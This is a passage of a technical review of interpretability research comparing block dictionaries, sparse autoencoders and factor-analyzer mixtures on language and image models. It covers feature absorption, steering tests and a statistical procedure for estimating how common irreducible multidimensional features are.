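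In this test, Dalili and Mahdavi scored the coordinates of a block separately, which makes full absorption less likely for blocks. When a block is active, all its coordinates are on, so a main coordinate is almost never exactly zero while another in the same block represents the letter. Mean absorption doesn't give blocks this advantage.

They also extended the test to ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and animals, where they scored whole blocks. This version favours units that cover a whole family. If the limit of ten main units still applies, an SAE with one clean atom per month would have two months left over, which the test could count as fully absorbed.

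Member prediction tests whether the units that detect a family also distinguish its members, which is close to the definition of capture. Dalili and Mahdavi selected one block of six directions, or up to six atoms, and trained a linear classifier on their coefficients. A unit was eligible only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. An atom that fires only on "Monday" would normally fail this condition, even though it would be ideal for identifying Mondays. The test therefore doesn't measure how much information the whole SAE contains about the member.

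### The matched comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained all their dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens of web text and three random seeds. Each dictionary had 24,576 decoder columns and about 120 active coordinates, which SASA divided into blocks of six. The baselines were a TopK SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. BatchTopK selects the strongest coefficients across a whole batch, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that some atoms stay general.

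| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| First letters, mean absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| First letters, full absorption | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Families, mean absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Families, full absorption | 25.0% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 10.9% |
| Explanation score | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

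The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale where 100% is the original performance and 0% is the performance with the activation set to zero. Blocks lose 1.3 points, while SAEs lose 0.3 to 0.4. In member prediction, SASA reached 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best SAE.

The result for first letters depends on the settings. Dalili and Mahdavi tried three dictionary widths, each with 60, 120 and 240 active coordinates. SASA had the lowest mean absorption in four of the nine combinations and the lowest full absorption in eight. We would expect this if coordinates that switch on together help mainly with full absorption.

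SASA had the lowest mean absorption for families in all nine combinations, although in one of them its lead was only half a point. Much of this advantage depends on block size. In dictionaries with 12,288 columns and 120 active coordinates, mean family absorption was 5.1% for blocks of eight, 25.5% for blocks of six and 51.4% for blocks of two, compared with 49.7% for the TopK SAE. Blocks of two therefore did no better than the TopK SAE's single atoms, even though two dimensions are enough to represent a circle.

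The advantage in member prediction is more robust. With up to 24 columns per family, blocks of two reached 92.4% accuracy in the same dictionaries, compared with 84.5% for the best SAE. But the eligibility rule seems to have limited the SAEs. With 30 active atoms, raising the limit from six atoms to 24 didn't change the accuracy of any of the three SAEs, probably because no more atoms were eligible.

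These comparisons match the number of active coordinates, which leaves the blocks with worse reconstructions. The dictionaries with 12,288 columns also allow a comparison at nearly equal cross-entropy scores:

| Dictionary | Active coordinates | Cross-entropy score | First letters, mean absorption | Families, mean absorption | Member prediction, 6 columns | Member prediction, 24 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
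| SASA | 240 | 99.3% | 14.8% | 36.6% | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 11.0% | 43.4% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 99.3% | 18.5% | 48.1% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Matryoshka | 60 | 99.2% | 15.3% | 45.9% | 59.9% | 76.9% |

Most of the blocks' lead disappears in this comparison. TopK has less absorption on first letters and nearly the same accuracy with six columns, and the difference in family absorption is smaller than the variation between seeds. Blocks keep a clear lead only when the classifier can use 24 columns. The comparison puts SASA at a disadvantage, since it needs four times as many active coordinates to reach the same score. Still, it shows that some of the gains in the main comparison come from sacrificing reconstruction accuracy.

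In this comparison, only the explanation scores use a random sample of units, which Dalili and Mahdavi drew from those eligible for scoring, 1,000 per dictionary. Blocks have a lower average score than atoms. Firing frequency is unlikely to explain this, because the average atom and the average block both fire on about 0.5% of tokens. The blocks may have broader meanings or may have merged unrelated features, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they are calculated without the blocks' coordinates.

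### Interventions on months and weekdays

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether blocks affect Mistral 7B's output. They chose the block in their layer 8 SASA dictionary whose norm best separated month names from other tokens, and chose a weekday block in the same way. The prompts repeated a sentence and stopped before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the activation at the first "Monday" and measured the probability that the next word would be any weekday name.

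In one experiment, they removed the activation's component in the block's subspace. In the other, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a steering vector equal to the block's average contribution on month or weekday names, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. The controls used the second-best block for the same concept, the block for the other concept, and random subspaces or vectors.

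| Intervention | No change | Chosen block | Second-best block | Other concept's block | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, removal | 86.1% | 40.9% | 85.9% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Months, addition, $\alpha = 2$ | 5.6% | 78.7% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Weekdays, removal | 90.0% | 45.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Weekdays, addition, $\alpha = 2$ | 5.0% | 80.1% | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% |

The effects are large and specific to the chosen blocks. Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed part also had almost no effect, so the size of the change doesn't explain the results. The month vector raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8% even in sentences written for weekdays. But about half of the original probability remained after removal, so the model must also represent the name outside the chosen block.

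These interventions don't show that the model uses the block's several dimensions. The steering vector is a single direction, and the total probability of all weekday names doesn't show which day the model would have predicted. A single atom for weekdays might work as well, but the experiment had no SAE baseline. A more relevant test would keep the length of the contribution fixed, move it around the circle inside the block, and check whether the predicted day changed accordingly. Engels and colleagues had already changed the model's predictions by moving activations around such circles, which suggests the test could succeed.

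Dalili and Mahdavi compared their SASA dictionary for Mistral with a published SAE on first letters. Mean absorption was 25.9% for SASA and 66.1% for the SAE, but sparsity alone could account for much of this difference. SASA had 80 active coordinates, while the SAE had 285 active atoms. On GPT-2, BatchTopK's mean absorption rose from 9.1% to 32.4% when the number of active atoms rose from 60 to 240.

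### Regions as units of control

Shafran and colleagues tested their mixtures of factor analyzers on a localization benchmark. The task is to find the part of an activation that represents a variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. The four variables are the continent, country and language associated with a place, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A learned mask selects the relevant components from each dictionary. The table gives accuracies for Gemma-2-2B and then Llama-3.1-8B. It includes DAS, a supervised method that learns a subspace for each variable, as a reference.

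| Variable | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7%, 70.6% | 85.7%, 81.6% | 84.2%, 81.1% |
| Language | 58.9%, 56.8% | 64.0%, 67.3% | 69.7%, 69.1% |
| Country | 56.1%, 57.6% | 60.0%, 62.8% | 67.7%, 64.1% |
| Answer position | 64.9%, 65.6% | 80.2%, 70.5% | 92.0%, 91.7% |

The mixtures did better than the SAEs every time, but they had an advantage in training. Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training examples, while the SAE scores came from the benchmark's earlier results.

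Two controls test which parts of the mixture matter. One uses only the centroids, and the other is a single factor analyzer, which has one centroid and one subspace for all activations. For the three place variables on Gemma, both did as well as the full mixture. Neither many regions nor separate subspaces were necessary, so these scores are weak evidence of how many dimensions the variables have. For the answer position on Gemma, accuracy fell from 80% with the full mixture to 39% with only the centroids and 35% with the single factor analyzer. Variation within regions matters there, but an answer's position could still be several one-dimensional features.

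To test steering, Shafran and colleagues used the larger mixtures they had trained on general text, and randomly sampled 250 centroids or SAE atoms for each comparison. While the model continued the words "I think that", they either moved its activation part of the way towards a centroid or added a multiple of an atom's direction. A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the unit's description. On Gemma, the median score for centroids was roughly twice that for SAE atoms. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better than both.

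The random sample makes this result more representative than the one for months and weekdays. But a centroid is a single point, and the steering test didn't use the subspace around it. The test therefore compares two ways of choosing a target for the activation, rather than multidimensional units with directions.

### Concepts that take many values

Most steering tests ask only whether a concept appears in the output. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, also ask whether the method can produce the concept's full range. A representation of animals should lead to texts about many kinds of animal, and only about animals. The benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years on four language models. It draws random points from the representation and moves the activation $h$ towards them:

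$$s = Lz + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha s .$$

The columns of $L$ span a subspace and $b$ is its centre. A language model scores each output for presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to the original instruction. A diversity score measures how evenly the outputs cover the possible values. The final score is the harmonic mean of these four scores and has a maximum of 2.

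On Gemma-3-1B, five methods that fit a subspace around the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Subspaces spanned by SAE atoms scored 0.99, and single directions from two supervised methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Most of the difference comes from the centre, so it is weaker evidence for subspaces than it appears. Points scattered in all directions around the average activation, with no learned subspace, scored 1.39, which is two thirds of the way from the SAE's score to the best score. Appapogu and colleagues set the centre $b$ to zero for the SAE, and when they did the same for the other subspaces, those scores fell.

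Scores generally changed surprisingly little as the number of dimensions rose from one to sixteen, though they improved slightly for some concepts. If producing a concept's full range needed several dimensions, a one-dimensional subspace with the right centre should have done clearly worse. On the three larger models, scattering points around the average worked much less well, so the choice of directions does matter for those models.

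For weekdays, the benchmark also includes a closed curve fitted through the average activation for each day. On Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.84 for the best subspace, 1.87 for prompting and 1.31 for the SAE. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.71, below prompting at 1.86 and the best subspace at 1.81. A single region from a mixture of factor analyzers scored 1.51 on Gemma-3-27B but only 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B.

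The benchmark doesn't include a block dictionary. The methods that did best learned from examples of the concept, while the SAEs learned from general text. Adding blocks would require a different sampling rule, because a block's subspace passes through the origin and sampling random points around the origin would put it at the same disadvantage as the SAE. Sampling from the block's contributions on real text would avoid this and would also preserve the shape of a circular feature.

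### Curve orientations in InceptionV1

The curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 are the clearest example of a block combining what other units divide. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, with gaps between the ranges. SAE atoms filled most of the gaps, but each still covered only some of the orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single block that stayed active at every orientation as they rotated synthetic curves through a full circle, and it reconstructed the whole family as a connected shape.

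The block also explains the older observation that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180°. One of the three loops in the block's contribution goes round twice as the orientation rotates through 360°, so the two curves fall on the same point of that loop. A neuron that takes input only from the loop's plane can't distinguish them. This relation is hard to see when every unit covers only a few orientations.

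Explanation scores would probably not reflect this advantage, because "curves facing up and to the left" is a good description of an atom. Fel and colleagues chose curves because earlier work had already established their structure, so the case shows that a block can recover a known multidimensional feature, but not how common such features are. The researchers also didn't alter the curve block to see how the classifier's output changed, so the evidence is descriptive. They did steer blocks in SDXL, an image generator, and different positions in a pretzel block produced different pretzel images, but these results are examples and not a measured comparison with an SAE.

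### What a random sample of units would add

Most of the evidence for blocks comes from concepts that researchers chose because they expected them to have several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi's member-prediction test uses at most four blocks for each of ten families, so it covers at most 40 of the 4,096 blocks in the GPT-2 dictionary, or about 1%. If blocks improved a score by 17 points for these 40 and by nothing for the rest, the average gain would be less than 0.2 points. The tests on families would give the same results whether the other 99% of blocks held circles, single directions or unrelated features.

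Fel and colleagues' test on the image model DINOv3 is less selective. It covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, although they still picked the unit that best detected each class. Blocks did better than atoms at every number of active units, but blocks have more coordinates than atoms when the number of active units is the same.

A random sample would show what a typical block does, but existing samples answer only part of that question. Dalili and Mahdavi used 1,000 randomly sampled units to test how well descriptions predict a block's norm, and Shafran and colleagues used 250 randomly sampled centroids to test how well single points work for steering. Shafran and colleagues also had a language model label the texts at both ends of each loading in randomly sampled regions. The model had the option of reporting no pattern but rarely did, which suggests that the coordinates of a typical region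 have some meaning. But it labelled each loading separately, so the labels don't show whether a region's loadings belong to one irreducible feature or to several one-dimensional ones. None of these studies reports a similar test on randomly chosen blocks of a block dictionary.

For each sampled block, one could ask annotators whether nearby positions share a meaning that distant ones lack, then move the contribution within the block and check whether the output changes as expected from that meaning. Groups of SAE atoms that tend to fire together should go through the same tests, since a group of one-dimensional features could also pass them. If 10% of 250 randomly chosen blocks passed, the standard error would be about two percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether blocks like the one for weekdays are rare or make up a substantial part of the dictionary.

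## Turning a fitted dictionary into an estimate of prevalence

A block dictionary can describe a layer well whatever its blocks contain. One block may hold a single line, another several unrelated lines, and a third a circle. To estimate prevalence, we have to test whether each block's contents are irreducible, and then allow for the test's errors.

### How many dimensions the blocks use

The simplest thing to measure is how many of its directions a block uses. Fel and colleagues did this on DINOv3 with the stable rank. If $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_r$ are the variances of an active block's coordinates along its main axes, then

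$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1} .$$

A block's stable rank is 1 if it varies along one axis and $r$ if it varies equally along all $r$ of its axes. As Fel and colleagues increased the number of directions per block to 16, the average stable rank levelled off near three. They conclude that DINOv3's features have about three dimensions on average, perhaps because the model is used for spatial tasks.

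This is compatible with the much higher effective rank, about ten, of the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks. For example, if one axis of a block has a variance of 1 and the other fifteen have 0.13 each, the block's stable rank is about 3, but its effective rank is between 11 and 12. The fifteen weak axes may belong to the feature or may only contain interference from other features, and neither measure distinguishes these cases. An average also gives little information about the share of blocks with each number of dimensions, because it would be three if every block had three dimensions, or if half had one and half had five.

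Even an exact rank for every block wouldn't tell us which blocks are irreducible:

| Contents of the block | Variances | Stable rank | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent scalars | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | no |
| Points spread evenly over a sphere | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | yes |
| Points spread around a narrow ellipse | 9, 1 | 1.1 | yes |

Counting every block with a stable rank above 2 would include the three scalars and miss the ellipse. Studies should also state which matrix they took the stable rank of. Fel and colleagues' appendix refers to the covariance of the coordinates, and the stable rank of the covariance matrix itself uses squared variances, which lowers the ellipse's score to 1.01.

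### The separability and mixture indices

Engels and colleagues test the definition of irreducibility more directly, with one index for each way in which a feature can be reducible. For a feature $f$ they define

$$S(f) = \min_R\, I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(v \cdot f + c)^2}\, \Big).$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts $a$ and $b$ of the feature, over all rotations $R$. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one part contains about the other, so, despite the name, a high $S$ means the feature does not separate into independent parts. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of values that fit into a narrow band around a line (or a plane or hyperplane, in more dimensions). An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

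Engels and colleagues compute both indices in two dimensions. For $S$, they rescale the values, clip them to a square with sides of length 6, and divide the square into a 40-by-40 grid. They estimate the mutual information from the number of points in each cell, repeat this for 1,000 rotation angles, and take the smallest result. For $M_\epsilon$, they set $\epsilon = 0.1$ and find the best band by gradient descent. A point is either inside the band or outside it, which gives no gradient, so they start with a blurred edge and sharpen it over 10,000 steps.

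Some ideal shapes show what values to expect. With the same grid and the same $\epsilon$, the indices come to roughly the following:

| Shape | $M_\epsilon$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 8% | 0 bits |
| Two perpendicular lines, never active together | over 50% | 1 bit |
| Circle | 22% | 1.8 bits |
| Filled disc | 8% | 0.2 bits |

The pair of lines shows why both indices are necessary. Its parts are dependent, because one is always zero when the other isn't, so only the mixture index detects that the pair is reducible. Even a perfect circle has a mixture index of 22%, because a band along its edge contains a long arc, so a cutoff of 20% would misclassify the circle as reducible.

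A circular feature that also varies in intensity is a harder case, because its values can fill a disc, and $S$ then falls from 1.8 bits to 0.2. Dividing each value by its length would restore the circle, but it would also turn a Gaussian cloud into a circle. Where the data allow, it is better to treat intensity as a separate axis, as Engels and colleagues did when they looked for the weekday circle on the second and third axes of its cluster.

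### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues had no blocks to test, so they formed groups from the atoms of standard SAEs. For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions. They ran text through the SAE, kept only one cluster's contributions at a time, and viewed them along their main axes of variation. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found three clear circles, one each for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century.

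Mistral 7B's SAE had too many atoms for the same clustering method, so the researchers linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set of atoms as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected around 2,000 and again found weekdays and months, but nothing else clearly irreducible. The clustering depended on the cutoff, with nearly all atoms in a single cluster at low values and every atom on its own at high values.

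The yield was therefore about 0.6% of the inspected clusters in GPT-2 and 0.1% in Mistral. These figures are not estimates of prevalence, because a cluster is not a feature and a person can overlook an unfamiliar shape. Engels and colleagues also calculated the indices for all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, averaging over up to four planes per cluster, and ranked the clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The clusters ranked above them may be false positives or irreducible features that nobody has recognised. Two of the top clusters, for the tokens "such" and "B", showed some grouping by the next word, which suggests they have some structure.

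The ranking also shows how much a count depends on the threshold. A cutoff just loose enough to include all three circles would accept 28 of the 1,000 clusters. Engels and colleagues also combined the two indices in another way, which ranked weekdays 8th, years 12th and months 105th. Setting the cutoff the same way would then accept 105 clusters, nearly four times as many, from the same data and indices.

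### Testing every block

Blocks make the clustering step unnecessary, because each block already has its own contribution to the activation. One can compute the indices directly from these contributions on the tokens where the block fires. A block of two directions has only one plane to test. For larger blocks, one can test the planes of the main axes, as Engels and colleagues did, but an average over planes may hide a circle that lies in only one of them. Reporting the result for each plane avoids this.

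The estimate of $S$ depends heavily on the number of samples. Two independent, uniformly distributed scalars should have $S = 0$, but they fill more than 500 cells of the grid, so with 1,000 samples most cells contain only a few points. Chance differences between the cells then look like dependence and add roughly 0.4 bits. With 10,000 samples the error falls to about 0.04 bits. In their synthetic examples, Engels and colleagues describe features below 0.5 bits as probably separable, so a sampling error of 0.4 bits could easily push a reducible block above that threshold.

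Rare blocks will therefore tend to look irreducible. If a block fires on 0.5% of tokens, collecting 10,000 samples takes 2 million tokens, but if it fires on one token in 100,000, it takes a billion. Using the same number of samples for every block would at least make the error similar across blocks. One can also estimate the error by shuffling one coordinate among the samples and recomputing the index, since shuffling removes any real dependence.

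Selecting blocks by norm creates another false signal. Suppose two independent Gaussian scalars share a block, and the block fires only when its norm exceeds one standard deviation. The selection removes 39% of the values and leaves a hole in the middle of the distribution. If one coordinate is close to zero, the other must then be large, so the two are no longer independent, and $S$ rises from 0 to about 0.4 bits. This reducible pair scores higher than the filled disc in the table, which is irreducible. More samples don't reduce this error, so it has to be measured on synthetic data that has gone through the same selection.

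### A full procedure

An estimate of prevalence could proceed as follows:

1. **Fit several dictionaries.** Train block dictionaries with different random seeds, and repeat this for several widths and block sizes.
2. **Merge split blocks.** Comparing directions won't reveal the two halves of a split feature, because they are usually nearly perpendicular. But a feature that splits with one seed may stay whole with another, as in Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic tests, so one can look for a block in one dictionary that covers the subspaces of two blocks in another. If the two also fire together, and their coordinates depend on each other, they should count as one.
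3. **Test the contents of each block.** Compute both indices from the same number of samples per block. If a block is reducible, divide it at the rotation that separates it best and test the parts, since a block of four directions could hold two independent circles.
4. **Test causal use.** Take a random sample of the blocks that pass and check whether later layers use their coordinates together.
5. **Measure the error rates.** Run the same steps on synthetic activations with known features and correct the count.
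6. **Report prevalence by count, by firings and by variance**, each with its uncertainty and the thresholds used.

The causal test is necessary because the indices describe only how values are distributed. Engels and colleagues considered but rejected a definition based on interventions, because it requires a particular set of prompts and so can't guide an open-ended search. When they asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday, Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and GPT-2 answered 8, about as many as expected from guessing. So although GPT-2 has a weekday circle, this task gives no evidence that it uses the circle to calculate.

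For Mistral, they replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. The model then favoured the answer for the new day. This also worked with the plane they had found by clustering atoms. On layer 8, the new answer's raw score exceeded the original answer's by an average of 2.0 with this plane and 2.6 with a circle fitted directly to the task. On layer 6, the plane still gave a difference of 2.3, while the circle fitted on layer 8 had almost no effect. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. A single direction can't represent an angle, so this is good evidence that the model uses both dimensions together.

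A causal test needs a task that depends on the feature, and most blocks won't come with one, so failing the test is weak evidence against a block. It would be better to report the share of blocks that pass the statistical test, and the share of those with confirmed causal use, than to count only blocks that pass both tests.

### Correcting for errors

Let $p$ be the true share of blocks that hold an irreducible feature. The test detects a share $s$ of these blocks (its sensitivity) and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the others (its false-positive rate). The share that tests positive is then

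$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f} .$$

If 30% of blocks test positive, the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 15%, the corrected share is

$$p = \frac{0.30 - 0.15}{0.80 - 0.15} \approx 23\% .$$

With 1,000 tested blocks, and error rates measured on 500 irreducible and 500 reducible synthetic blocks, the standard error is about three percentage points. The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the test makes errors as often on real blocks as on synthetic ones. The table shows the corrected share for other error rates, still with 30% of blocks testing positive.

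| False-positive rate | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 33% |
| 15% | 33% | 23% |
| 25% | 14% | 9% |

The false-positive rate is harder to measure than the sensitivity because it requires synthetic data with realistic correlations between one-dimensional features. It also has a larger effect on the estimate, especially if irreducible features are rare. Suppose that 6% of blocks test positive and the sensitivity is 80%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the corrected share is 1.3%, but with a rate of 6% it is zero. A test with error rates like these could show that irreducible features are uncommon, but it couldn't distinguish a share of 1% from zero.

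The corrected figure is a share of blocks and must still be converted into a share of features. Suppose that 23% of 1,000 blocks hold an irreducible feature, that each such feature still takes up 1.25 blocks on average, and that every other block holds two one-dimensional features. The dictionary then contains about 185 irreducible features and 1,540 others, so about 11% of its features are irreducible. This estimate covers only the features that the dictionary has learned, and the dictionary probably lacks most of the rare ones.

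For prevalence by firings, each block counts in proportion to how often it fires. The correction should then be made separately for frequent and rare blocks, because the test is less reliable for rare ones. In the following example, 30% of the 1,000 blocks again test positive:

| Blocks | Fire on | Test positive | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% of tokens | 40% | 90% | 5% | 41% |
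| 800 | 0.05% of tokens | 27.5% | 75% | 20% | 14% |

Irreducible blocks make up 19% of the blocks but account for 37% of the firings. Their share by variance is calculated the same way, with each block weighted by the variance of its contribution. The variances of all the blocks should add up to roughly the variance of the whole reconstruction. If they don't, the blocks overlap too much for these shares to be read as fractions of the reconstruction's variance.

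### Whether there is one correct decomposition

The procedure assumes that a layer has a definite set of features to count. This may be false, because the same activations can have several reasonable decompositions.

Suppose a model has a direction for each of a thousand animals, all within a fifty-dimensional subspace that also has fifty mutually perpendicular directions for attributes such as size and furriness. The activation for an elephant can be written as one animal feature or as a combination of fifty attributes, but the sum of both would be twice the actual activation. Some later parts of the model read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the furriness direction, for example to predict an allergy. The model uses both sets of directions, but no dictionary can have all 1,050 as its units and also give each the strength that the model reads.

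One objection is that an elephant defined entirely by its attributes is not a separate feature, since the model couldn't represent an elephant with arbitrary other attributes. But some parts of the model still respond to the elephant direction in particular, and they are very hard to understand in terms of a list of attributes. The disagreement is over whether a feature is an independent way in which activations vary or a quantity that later layers use.

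Prevalence can change a lot with the choice. Suppose the layer also has fifty irreducible features, which together fire once per token on average, and an animal appears on 10% of tokens.

| Decomposition | Other features | Irreducible, by count | Irreducible, by firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1,000 | 5% | 91% |
| Attributes | 50 | 50% | 17% |

The share by variance would hardly change, because the animals and the attributes describe the same part of the activation and contribute nearly the same total variance. This makes it the safest of the three measures when the decomposition is in doubt, but it would still change if someone treated the whole subspace as one fifty-dimensional irreducible feature.

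Evidence from real SAEs suggests a similar ambiguity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE atoms form a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further. They inserted atoms from larger GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones. Some atoms improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. Others made it worse unless they replaced similar atoms already there.

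They then trained a second SAE, with 2,304 units, on the 49,152 atom directions of a large SAE. It described each atom with about four units. An atom for Albert Einstein, for example, split into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. A language model given only the descriptions of an atom's units picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time. However, the units explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully describe many of the atoms.

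Leask and colleagues think sparsity encourages such combinations, because a blue square can be represented with one active atom if the dictionary has an atom for blue squares, but needs two if blue and square have separate atoms. A block could combine colour and shape for the same reason. The irreducibility test partly guards against this, because it would find that the two parts are independent. But the test can't determine how many one-dimensional features there are, and prevalence by count depends on that number.

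### Whether the same features reappear

If a decomposition reflects the model rather than chance in its own training, it should reappear when training is repeated. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They counted an atom as recovered if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of them. Training on more data reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. These figures depend on the similarity threshold, and a stricter one raises the unstable share.

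The unstable atoms seldom reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. One would expect this if the SAEs had found multidimensional features and picked different axes for them each time, or if one-dimensional features were crowded into a small space. In a synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues, all 100 features were one-dimensional, but 80 had general directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while atoms for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also far too large to be a single feature, with an effective rank of 450 to 500 out of 768. We therefore can't use the share of unstable atoms to estimate the share of irreducible features.

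The method would still be useful for blocks. If a block's subspace reappears with most seeds, its position is unlikely to be an accident of training, and the irreducibility test can then show what it contains. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any atoms were stable, although many received plausible automatic descriptions. Running the whole procedure on a random model would be a good control, because any blocks that pass can't reflect anything learned in the model's training.

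Peng and colleagues give the strongest reply to the objection that decompositions are arbitrary. Their uniqueness theorem allows both an animal dictionary and an attribute dictionary to describe the animal subspace exactly. If only one animal is present at a time, the animal dictionary needs one active atom and the attribute dictionary needs about fifty, so only the animal dictionary is efficient in the theorem's sense. This shows which description is shorter, but not which directions the later layers use.

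There is also evidence that real SAEs converge. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, whereas principal component analysis gave a median overlap of 1% and never more than 15%. Some broad features, such as the one for words beginning with "a", seemed to split as the SAEs grew but came back at larger sizes. The "a" feature no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could activate more atoms, so some apparent ambiguity may come from allowing too few active atoms.

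The two groups disagree about which atoms are basic. Leask and colleagues break the atoms of a large SAE into units that resemble those of a small one, while Peng and colleagues break the atoms of a small SAE into units that resemble those of a large one. In one of Peng and colleagues' small SAEs, a single atom responded both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers films, and the atoms of a larger SAE separated the two. Both decompositions can produce sensible labels, so such labels don't show which atoms are basic.

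The theorem covers only one-dimensional features, so it helps less with irreducible multidimensional ones. A non-negative SAE needs three atoms to represent a circle. These lie in one plane, so each is a combination of the other two, which the theorem's conditions rule out. The persistence tests don't have this limitation and could be repeated with blocks, by training block dictionaries of several widths on different texts and checking how many of the blocks that pass the irreducibility test keep the same subspace across dictionaries. If most did, the estimate would no longer depend on one arbitrary dictionary.
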